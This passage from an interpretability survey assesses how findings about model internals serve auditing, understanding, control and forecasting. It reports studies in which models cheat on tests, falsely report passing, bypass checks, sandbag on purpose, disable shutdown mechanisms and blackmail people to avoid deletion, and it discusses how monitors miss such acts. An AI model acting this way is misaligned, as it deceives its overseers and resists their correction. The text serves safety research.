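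Stronger subtraction can produce a misleading result. At a strength of 0.5, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even straight after a message that it had failed. It no longer registered its failures, so nothing prompted it to cheat. The usual check, whether the model could still solve an honest version of the task, did not reveal this fault because in that version the test does pass. At 0.25, the model still identified the tests as contradictory and kept submitting honest fixes.

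A successful reduction also does not rule out other ways of producing the behaviour. With task badness subtracted at a strength of 0.25, Qwen still cheated in 39% of runs. Even the rate of zero in the blackmail scenarios applies only to the scenarios tested. Adding and subtracting a representation also need separate tests. In GPT-OSS, subtracting task badness reduced cheating but adding it did not increase cheating, an asymmetry like that of the cheese vector in the maze agent.

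There is good evidence that engineers can use emotion vectors to control some models' conduct, provided they test for side effects and for damage to the model's understanding of its situation. For researchers trying to understand the models, the evidence shows that these representations influence decisions, but not how the later layers turn them into a choice or how much of the unprompted misconduct they explain.

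### Emotion readings as a warning

Anthropic suggests monitoring the emotion vectors during training and use. A spike in desperation or panic could trigger a closer look at what the model is doing. One advantage is that desperation could precede many kinds of misconduct, so monitoring it could help catch kinds that nobody has thought to list.

As in the auditing game, a reliable association is enough if it leads people to something they can check. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic has used signs of negative emotion this way to find and fix badly framed tasks in training.

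Predicting cheating during a run is harder. Most of the Qwen runs without cheating (73%) at some point reached the level of task badness at which other runs turned to cheating, so an alarm set at that level would go off in most runs without cheating. The rise within a run is more informative. In a random pair of one run with cheating and one without, the run with cheating shows the larger rise about 77% of the time. But the researchers measured this rise just before the first act of cheating, and that timing would not be available to a live monitor. In GPT-OSS, task badness was as high in runs that failed without cheating as in runs with cheating, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

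Hollowell identified the token in a large collection of text that activated each emotion vector most strongly. For at least 52% of the vectors, that token had no conceptual content. The surrounding passage usually fit the emotion, so a monitor should average activation over a passage instead of reacting to single tokens.

An auditor who wants to rule out misconduct needs more than this. Representations of pleasant emotions were more active than usual before Mythos Preview's destructive acts, so an alarm for desperation would probably not have gone off. Peiris's proposed test would show whether any emotion vector would have given warning of the two cover-ups.

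## Predicting what a language model will do when its situation or training changes

An alarm for desperation can at best warn of misconduct a few turns ahead. Developers would also like to predict how a model will behave on untried prompts and after further training. The best forecast of the maze agent's choices used only distances in the maze, so a forecast based on activations is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than one based on what anyone can observe.

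### Unplanned behaviours and edited prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps predict what the model will do when somebody edits the prompt.

One example is a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model. A user asked it to explain a program that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. If the names "max" and "min" misled it, other names should prevent the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses when the names were "a" and "b", and in about 57% of responses when they were "upper" and "lower". Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference.

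The researchers built an automated pipeline, CHIVE, to find and investigate thousands of such behaviours. Earlier studies mostly planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether it influenced the answer, whereas CHIVE starts from behaviours that nobody planned. For the main evaluation, the researchers took 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour, it wrote a yes-or-no question, which another model used to count how often the behaviour occurred.

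An investigating agent then ran about 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment, it edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and measured how much the frequency of the behaviour changed. A separate judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the researchers kept only investigations with high scores.

The explanations may still be partly wrong, so the researchers tested predictors on the measured outcomes. Each test item claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they left out anything in between. A rate measured from 30 responses can easily be off by 10 points, and the gap keeps most labels from depending on chance. The false claims are plausible, because each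 comes from a hypothesis that the investigating agent considered worth testing. After the researchers removed claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or confounded, and balanced true and false ones, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and the claim and gave a probability that the claim was true. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

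Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were an SAE, an activation oracle like the one in AuditBench, and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes in words the activations at a chosen token. To check that the result did not depend on one predictor, the researchers repeated the test with models from two other companies.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
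|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers tried to reverse this result by varying the number of calls and tokens, rewriting the instructions, and using another model overnight to optimize prompts and settings for each tool. They also repeated the evaluation on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. The tools did not help in any of these tests.

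### Why the tools did not help

The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, sometimes for good reasons. For example, Gemma had recommended MiniLM as the best small model for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its answer if the prompt required the chatbot to reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor reasoned that the added requirement was unlikely to change Gemma's answer. It lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false.

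In another case, the NLA misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one. Gemma used "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Since xqc is also a well-known streamer, many of the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers. The predictor concluded that changing the default would not affect the behaviour, but the change eliminated it.

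The tool outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the NLA's output explicitly named the edited feature as the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues in favour of the claim appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the forecast from the transcript raised its AUROC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

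This partly explains the contrast with audits of fine-tuned models, where similar tools have helped. The traces of narrow fine-tuning stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is normally part of the prompt. Readers can see the whole prompt, but they don't know which part matters.

Researchers often defend such tools as a way to generate hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models that could not have read about the cases. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.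 Four cases are not many, though, and a tool could still help scan thousands of transcripts for something unusual.

The results also matter for claims about what a model believed. Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards to support such claims, for example that a model regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that this claim is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it thought the bypass was illegitimate, which is a prediction about its behavior. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive, and stating separately what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

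The study is limited evidence about goals. Most of the behaviours it covers are simple mistakes or odd choices, and a sustained plan to deceive a grader might have a clearer representation. Its tools read activations but do not trace circuits. The researchers also did not let predictors intervene on the model, because a predictor that could change the prompt would be running the experiment rather than predicting its result.

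### Learning to forecast from examples

Training on examples of past experiments helped where the tools did not. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. They then gave each model one of its own transcripts and had it predict whether a given edit would change what it had done. Both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on investigations left out of the training and on transcripts from Petri, which were also not in the training data.

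The skill carried over to a different kind of question, in which the prompt contains a hint and the model must predict whether its answer would change without the hint. In one version, people describe a quarrel and the user adds an opinion about who was at fault. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of cases where it had not. The larger model became better at ranking the cases but still predicted a change far too rarely, identifying only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

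Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model can make such forecasts because it has access to its own internal states. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, and Qwen on data about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models had apparently learned regularities in behaviour that another model can learn equally well.

### When the mechanism is known

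*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for internal evidence. The researchers predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly when familiar tasks appeared in unfamiliar forms. One task used a version of the Mary and John sentences, in which the model has to find the name that occurs only once. The others were to judge whether a price lies within a range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions, and follow an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter.

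Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts with an algorithm that earlier research found in the model. For the task with names, the algorithm computes a position, which records whether the first or second name is correct. The researchers look for the part of the activations that carries this position and confirm its location by activation patching.

They can then use it on a new input. Suppose the model has answered a new sentence with the second name. The researchers copy the position from that run into k runs on familiar sentences, which the model normally gets right, and count how often it now gives the second name there:

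score = (runs that give the answer the algorithm implies) / k

If 9 of 10 runs do so, the score is 0.9. The model then probably computed the position in its usual way, so its answer to the new sentence is probably right. A score of 0.3 suggests that it reached its answer in some other way. Another method, value probing, takes less computation because it needs no transplants. It trains a classifier on the possible values of the variable and uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast, but it was generally less accurate.

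The comparison methods used either the probabilities the model gave its own answers or probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones without regard to the mechanism. The table gives AUROC for five of the ten changes the researchers tested.

| Change to the task | Best score from the model's own probabilities | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
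| Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City task in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Extra misleading option in multiple choice | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Probes that do well on ordinary inputs can evidently rely on cues that stop working when the input changes.

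Several differences could explain why internal evidence helped here and not in CHIVE. Huang and colleagues run the model on the new input and then judge its answer, whereas the predictors in CHIVE are given the original prompt and must predict the effect of an edit. Counterfactual simulation also intervenes on the activations, which CHIVE forbids, and starts from a mechanism that researchers have already worked out. The advantage was small for multiple-choice questions, where researchers know how the model selects an option but not how it solves the problem. On ordinary questions of this type, the model's own probabilities did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785).

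Huang and colleagues also did not compare their method with a capable reader who sees the question and the answer. Anyone can check which name occurs once or whether 7 lies between 5 and 10, so such a reader would probably beat every method in the table on those tasks. The study gives good evidence that, under new conditions, parts of the network that cause the answer predict its correctness more reliably than parts that merely correlate with correctness. It does not show that examining the network predicts correctness better than reading the question and answer.

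A causal role is not always enough for prediction either. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them whether the answer is right or wrong. The chess network's look-ahead, which later layers sometimes override, is a poor predictor for the same reason.

### Forecasting the effects of training

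Someone predicting the effect of a change in training cannot test the resulting model, because it does not exist yet. The best-known surprising result of such a change is emergent misalignment. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors as a way to monitor and predict such shifts. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil". According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they obtained the vector by comparing a model's activations when prompted to show the trait with its activations when prompted to suppress it. Steering with the vector can bring the trait out or suppress it.

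To turn the vector into a forecast, researchers can run the training examples through the model before any training takes place. If d is the trait direction, scaled to length 1, they calculate:

expected push = (average activation on the training answers − average activation on the model's own answers) · d

The comparison with the model's own answers matters because a question about crime may activate the "evil" direction regardless of who answers it. A large positive result means the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do, so fine-tuning should move the model toward that trait. A result near zero suggests little change in the trait.

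The forecast assumes that a direction measured before training still has the same meaning afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption, because persona vectors taken from a model early in its pretraining on general text still steered the finished chatbot.

But movement along one direction can be a poor sign of misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on various datasets, saved each model every ten steps, and measured how its activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved from their values before training. They used a separate behavioural test to determine which saved versions were dangerous. A monitor based on an "evil" persona vector missed only 3.7% of the dangerous versions but raised a false alarm on 25.5% of the safe ones.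 A monitor that combined seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, missed 1.8% and raised a false alarm on 2.0%.

A further experiment suggests why one direction is not enough. Nghiem and colleagues trained some models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the model stayed safe. The combination of traits distinguished the two cases better than the distance the activations moved did.

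Even the better monitor detected misalignment more often than it predicted it. Across 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour became dangerous in four, at the same saved version of the model in 16, and afterwards in four. It also depended on conditions similar to those the researchers had calibrated it for. When they applied it to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating it, the version of the monitor that had worked best missed every dangerous case.

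*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts that are made before training and need no activations. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions that combine 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset will clearly increase a certain misbehaviour, as measured by 200 multiple-choice questions. The test used datasets the forecaster had not seen and the five most capable models, whose results it had not seen either.

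Leading language models were bad at this when the researchers simply asked them for a probability, with AUROCs ranging from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.65. A forecaster that breaks the problem into parts reached 0.801. In this system, an AI agent reads samples of the data and reports what is wrong with them. Another model then rates how consistently the data push towards each misbehaviour, and the highest rating serves as a measure of how broadly corrupting the data are. A simple formula, fitted to past results, combines the highest rating, the rating for the misbehaviour being predicted, how often that misbehaviour has emerged in other models, and how prone the new model already is to it.

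The formula relied mostly on the measure of broad corruption, as one would expect if narrow bad examples cause a general change of character. The forecasts were useful but far from certain. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of test cases, so always forecasting a probability of 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the system.

These results do not show whether activations would improve a forecast made before training. Chen and colleagues could not test a method that needs activations, because many of their models are available only through a company's interface. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes such a method, motivated by data whose effects neither people nor leading language models could recognize by reading. A persona vector might reveal something in such data that a reader would miss. When data are visibly corrupt, a forecast from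 the vector has to be more accurate than one made by reading the data to be useful. Reading may be enough in that case, just as a record of training was enough to forecast the maze agents' preferences.

Both studies also cover only a small part of training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples at a time, and neither study used reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data, the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in simulated conversations with one of these models.

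### Motives as forecasts

An explanation of why a model misbehaved implies a prediction about what it will do later. Suppose a model deletes code that monitors it. If it was confused and only trying to speed up a program, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should stop it from happening again. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses this example to argue for "model forensics", which means investigating why a model did something concerning. The post counts an act as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model did not realize it was doing harm.

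*Model Incrimination* describes the usual two-step method. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then change the prompt or environment to see which motive correctly predicts the result. They rarely know the true motive, so they look for agreement between independent experiments.

In one investigation, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for a certain type of error to a software library. The library already contained many such errors, which blocked the change. Kimi was supposed to fix them, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. Kimi took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as predicted if its motive was to avoid effort. It never advised somebody else in the same position to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if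 it had misunderstood the task.

The investigators then asked whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting it to hide the shortcut if it knew. Kimi was no more likely to choose the narrower review after taking a shortcut. They concluded that it was avoiding effort, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also noted that it might have suspected a test or not understood that it could hide the shortcut.

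Several motives can contribute to the same behavior. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Aditya and Gerson studied a test in which Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email to investors and discovers that the company's main client uses its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, the rate fell to 35%, a much larger drop than any other single change produced. The rate approached zero only after they also removed several other reasons to add a warning.

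Ethical concern was therefore the largest single influence, but it would have poorly predicted what the model does in a new setting. Given the same facts, Kimi disclosed them in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. If concern about the abuse had mainly driven disclosure, the rates for the reporter and the regulator should have been especially high. The recipient's financial stake evidently mattered too, which the researchers discovered only because they changed the recipient.

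Deliberate underperformance is harder to interpret. In one type of test, a model taking a mathematics exam finds a document describing what will happen to its deployment if it scores too well. Some models then give wrong answers on purpose. Because they do this after learning of a consequence that depends on their score, they may want to avoid that consequence, which would be a serious sign of misalignment. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that DeepSeek R1 often took the document as an instruction to do badly. Training may encourage this interpretation, because a surprising document in a training task is usually there for a reason.

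The low scores fit both motives. To separate them, investigators need changes for which the two motives lead to different forecasts.

| Change to the test | If the model took the document as an instruction | If the model wants to avoid the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The user explains that the document is only background and asks for the best possible score | Scores recover | Scores stay low |
| The document attaches the same consequence to low scores | Scores recover | Scores recover |
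| The consequence is clear from the situation, but no document describes it | Normal scores | Low scores |
| Somebody asks the model afterwards whether it did its best | It admits that it did not | It may conceal this |

The second change reverses the behaviour, but both motives predict that, so it would be useless as a test. The first change is more informative but not conclusive, because a model that wants to avoid the consequence might still do well after the clarification if it suspects that somebody is checking.

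Similar disputes have arisen over self-preservation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though they had been told to allow shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when the investigators made clear that this instruction took priority over the problems, as would be expected if the models had been unsure which instruction to follow. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. Removing a line that told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals cut the rate from 86% to 18%. The line therefore explains most of the blackmail in that test, but a forecaster would want to know which motive is behind the remaining 18%.

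## What each purpose requires of a finding

An engineer could count the fall in Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate as progress, but an auditor would still have to report that the model blackmails people, and a forecaster still wouldn't know when it will next do so.

Sharkey and colleagues argue that different aims need descriptions of different depth and coverage. A shallow description links a component only to certain inputs or outputs, while a deep one explains how it interacts with other components. Coverage can mean how much of the network researchers describe or how wide a range of tasks they study. These distinctions roughly match faithfulness, completeness and generalization, and we can use the cases to judge how much of each a purpose needs.

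### Auditing

An auditor's positive finding is a claim that the model has an unwanted objective or behaviour. Other people can check this by watching the model or reading its training data, so the internal evidence only has to show them where to look. Sharkey and colleagues note that features that merely recognize deception may be hard to distinguish from mechanisms that cause it, but a method that flags both will still catch the mechanisms. A positive finding therefore needs little faithfulness and no completeness.

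An auditor does need a finding to be quick to check. If a method flags 50 features and only one matters, an auditor who takes them in random order will examine about 25 on average before reaching it. A filter can shorten the list. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that worked on a model trained to keep a word secret. It flags concepts that are active where the assistant's turn begins but appear nowhere in the conversation.

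An auditor who finds nothing and calls the model safe makes a claim about the whole network and every situation in which people will use it. According to Sharkey and colleagues, showing that no mechanism would make a model deliberately misbehave would require substantial progress both in dividing networks into parts and in describing those parts. A narrower claim may be possible sooner. If researchers could list every component, even basic descriptions might show that none relates to bioweapons.

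Until somebody can make such a list, the auditor needs a miss rate that was measured on models with known behaviours and that applies to the model under audit. The best tool in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in about 13% of runs on one group of document-trained models and about 69% of runs on conversation-trained ones. An auditor who doesn't know which group a new model resembles can't say much about the chance of a miss.

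A single test that finds no effect is even weaker evidence. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that such a test supports only the verdict "not established", and only for the intervention, location, measure and strength that the researchers tried. The network could still carry the same information in another form or through other components.

### Understanding

An explanation with the wrong intermediate steps is wrong even if it predicts every output, so explanatory faithfulness comes first. Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how easily researchers can overestimate it. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.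 Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation nevertheless uses the expert's choice.

One result suggests that comparisons with random vectors or random channels, which several of the cases above rely on, can be too lenient. In one model, a direction in the activations tracked the named option with an R² of 0.95, and editing along it had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the named option, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

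An intervention can have a real effect while targeting only part of the mechanism. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) patched the activations of a language model that had to track states such as locked and unlocked. Patching along a single direction worked about as well as patching the full activation, while patching along random directions had no effect. The paper concludes that editing this direction is enough to shift the output, but the model may also rely on other directions.

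How much an account's gaps matter depends on the scope of the claim. An existence proof, such as the one Jenner and colleagues gave for look-ahead in chess, needs only a set of well-controlled cases, and missing other routes to the same move doesn't weaken it. An account of how the Sokoban agent plans has to cover the whole algorithm, so every unlabelled channel and unexplained switch between boxes counts against it. Taufeeque and colleagues rightly describe their account as partial.

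Papers often blur this difference. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example by calling *a* circuit *the* circuit. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

### Control

An engineer claims that an edit produces the desired change and leaves the model's other abilities intact. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose that such an edit should do better than ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, since comparing it only with other interpretability methods is "grading on a curve". The edit should also work across different inputs and models, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged on standard tests.

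They also ask for mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that intervening on the identified components produces the predicted changes and no others. An edit can meet this standard without using the mechanism the model normally uses. The thesis summary *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that this may be true of the edit that redirected the agent in the game with three keys. An engineer can still use the edit. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that steering identifies a way to manipulate a concept, but showing that the model itself computes with that concept takes further evidence.

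An unnatural edit needs more testing because the engineer can't assume that the model will behave as usual in a state it never reaches by itself. For example, strong steering made Qwen report that failed tests had passed.

Showing that an edit works does not show that it spares other abilities. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves this for networks with one hidden layer. Deleting neurons that only the unwanted skill uses leaves the other skills unchanged. But if a steering vector also reaches the output for another skill, it shifts that output in proportion to the vector's strength, at least until a neuron switches on or off. A strong enough vector can destroy the other skill.

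### Inducing and suppressing a behaviour

When several routes can each produce a behaviour, an engineer needs to find only one to induce it but all of them to suppress it. For example, switching on either route makes the two-route agent seek its target, but stopping it requires switching off both.

Trained networks often behave this way. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of features behind a language model's personas, reports that ablating a single SAE feature rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it. Other features can carry the same information, and the model can recover it from other tokens. The study therefore tests features by steering, which adds a signal without having to remove the others. In the game with three keys, editing one channel at one place could draw the agent to that place. Reliably keeping the agent out of part of the maze took 13 of a layer's 32 channels,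 and leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

Other results seem to contradict this. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) steered a language model along five directions derived from its training gradients. All five could suppress their target behaviour almost completely, but only two, for bulleted lists and code, could increase it substantially. The paper suggests that suppression only has to disrupt one pathway, while amplification has to beat many competing alternatives. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tried to make a model name the capital of a different US state by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features for the new one. This succeeded for 31.5% of 2,450 pairs of states, or 43.6% with a better choice of features. In one failure, the edit suppressed Kansas, but the model named Oklahoma City instead of the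 capital of New Hampshire.

This is partly because the rule depends on a behaviour having alternative routes. If a behaviour requires both A and B, breaking either one stops it, while inducing it takes both. Naming the right capital takes several steps that all have to succeed, so it can be broken at any of them.

Damage to a model can also look like successful suppression of a behaviour. In the experiments on capitals, random features often suppressed the original answer too, but they produced the desired new answer in only 0.2% of pairs, or 0.7% after a search for better strengths. An engineer who sees a behaviour disappear should therefore check that the edit did not simply disrupt the model.

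Finally, suppression on the tested prompts may not last. In the same study, an attempt to replace the painter Johannes Vermeer with Pablo Picasso involved ablating 88 features, yet the probability of "Johannes" rose again to about 50% two tokens later. The asymmetry is therefore more about what an engineer has to establish than how difficult each edit is. One clear success shows that an edit can induce a behaviour, but even after many successful suppressions, the model may still produce the behaviour through an untested route.

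A stronger push does not always solve this problem. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* proves that a larger dose of steering can undo a removal that a smaller dose achieved. For example, suppose a network shows a skill when its output is above zero, three neurons contribute to the output, and steering of strength s lowers the input to each:

output = −2 + 3 × max(0, 1 − s) − 2 × max(0, 3 − s) + max(0, 6 − s)

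Without steering, the output is 1, so the skill is present. At s = 1 the output is −1 and the skill is gone. At s = 3 the output is 1 again and the skill returns, because steering has now switched off the middle neuron, which was suppressing it. At s = 6 all three neurons are off, the output is −2, and stronger steering can't bring the skill back. A lost skill can't return as steering increases if every neuron in the circuit promotes it, but an engineer can only check this after identifying the whole circuit.

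### Forecasting

A forecast has to be accurate on cases that were not used to make it, and more accurate than a forecast based on what anyone can observe. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) trained a readout on an agent's activations to predict how strongly the agent favours one action over the others. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values. A baseline using only length reached 0.644, so the activations contributed only the improvement over that figure.

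The comparison must also be with a capable forecaster. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and tested whether the explanations helped other models predict it. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

A forecaster does not need a causal link. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* also tried steering, transplanting and ablating the activations behind its readout, but none of these reliably made the agent take the intended action. The paper had no steering direction known to work in this model for comparison, so the failure may be partly due to the methods. It rules out using this finding for control, at least with these methods, but does not make the predictions less accurate.

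Forecasting from correlations becomes risky when conditions change, as Huang and colleagues found with probes. Forecasting from a mechanism requires knowing enough of the influences on a decision to predict which one will prevail, and knowing only about the chess network's look-ahead is not enough. Sharkey and colleagues write that forecasts about further training also require an account of how the mechanisms change as the network learns.

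| Purpose | Faithfulness | Completeness | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | A correlation is enough for a lead that others can confirm. A clean result needs a search that would detect the problem. | A lead needs none. A clean result needs all relevant parts of the network or, failing that, a known miss rate. | The miss rate must apply to the model under audit and to the situations in which people will use it. |
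| Understanding | The intermediate steps must match the network's own. | An existence proof needs little. A whole algorithm needs every important part. | As wide as the claim. |
| Control | The edit must have the intended effect, by whatever mechanism. | One route is enough to induce a behaviour. Suppressing it takes all of them. | The effect must hold, and other abilities survive, wherever the engineer will use the edit. |
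| Forecasting | A correlation is enough while conditions stay the same. The mechanism matters when they change. | Enough of the influences to predict the outcome. | Accuracy on new cases must beat a forecast from behaviour. |

### One finding, four purposes

Suppose a researcher has found route A in the toy agent but not route B. In 100 runs in a familiar building, both routes are active in 80 and neither is active in the other 20. In 100 runs in a new building, both are active in 20, only B is active in 60, and neither is active in the other 20. The agent therefore seeks its target in 80 of the 100 runs in each building.

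| Use of the finding | Result | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing: follow up A as a lead | Watching the agent confirms that it seeks the target | Yes |
| Auditing: call the agent safe once A is off | It still seeks the target in 80 familiar runs | No |
| Understanding: "A can drive the agent to the target" | The agent seeks the target with only A working | Yes |
| Understanding: "A is the mechanism" | B works without A | No |
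| Control: make the agent seek the target | Switching on A works in the 20 idle runs | Yes |
| Control: stop the agent seeking the target | Switching off A changes none of the 80 familiar runs | No |
| Forecasting in the familiar building | Reading A is right in 100 runs, always guessing "yes" in 80 | Yes |
| Forecasting in the new building | Reading A is right in 40 runs, always guessing "yes" in 80 | No |

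The network and the finding are the same in every row. If the researcher also found B, each "No" would become a "Yes", but the researcher would still have to show that there is no third route before anyone could rely on the clean audit or the suppression.

### Grading channel 55

The maze agent's channel 55 is similarly mixed as evidence for an auditor. It would be a good lead, because it visibly follows the cheese and anyone can confirm by watching that the mouse often seeks cheese. But it couldn't support a clean result, because ten other channels also follow the cheese, the channel gives no information about the unwanted pursuit of the corner, and nobody has measured how often a search by eye misses a goal.

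For understanding, channel 55 supports the claim that some part of the network carries the cheese's position and influences the moves. When Mini and colleagues resampled this channel alone from another maze, the action probabilities changed by 0.31% on average if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze and by 0.18% if it was in the same place. For channel 52, chosen at random, both figures were 0.06%. The larger change when the cheese's position differed fits the claim, but more than half of the effect remains when the position stays the same, as it does with all eleven channels together. A fuller account would need to include the later layers.

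For control, the channel shows the asymmetry clearly. Setting one activation often redirects the mouse, but setting the whole channel to zero makes the mouse only slightly less likely to seek the cheese. Editing more channels worked better even when the single-channel edits were larger, so a larger edit to one channel doesn't make up for the routes it misses. The edit also fails the comparison Orgad and colleagues ask for, which is with a simple alternative. Putting cheese on the target square attracts the mouse more strongly than the edit does, so the edit would be worth using only if an engineer could not change the picture.

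Nobody has tested how useful the channel is for forecasting. A fair test would add its activations to the distance-based regression and check whether accuracy on held-out mazes improves. The regression also has support from more networks. Mini and colleagues refitted it on 13 networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, and the signs of its weights mostly stayed the same. The account of channel 55 comes from one network.

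### Borrowed evidence

Some evidence bears on more than one purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues used steering, a technique for control, to audit the models in AuditBench. For every question, the investigator agent saw the model's normal answer and a steered one. The agent did worse than with chat alone when the steering vector was derived from the difference between honest and dishonest answers. Another vector, derived from openings that tend to draw out confessions, was among the best internal tools, and the agent did better with it than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

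When an auditor uses steering, the requirements for auditing apply rather than those for control, because the auditor wants to know what the model does without steering. One route is enough to induce a behaviour, so a confession or act of sabotage produced by steering shows only what the network can produce. The auditor has to treat it as a lead and confirm it on the unsteered model. The steering vectors don't have to meet an engineer's standards for control, because nobody plans to run the model with them.

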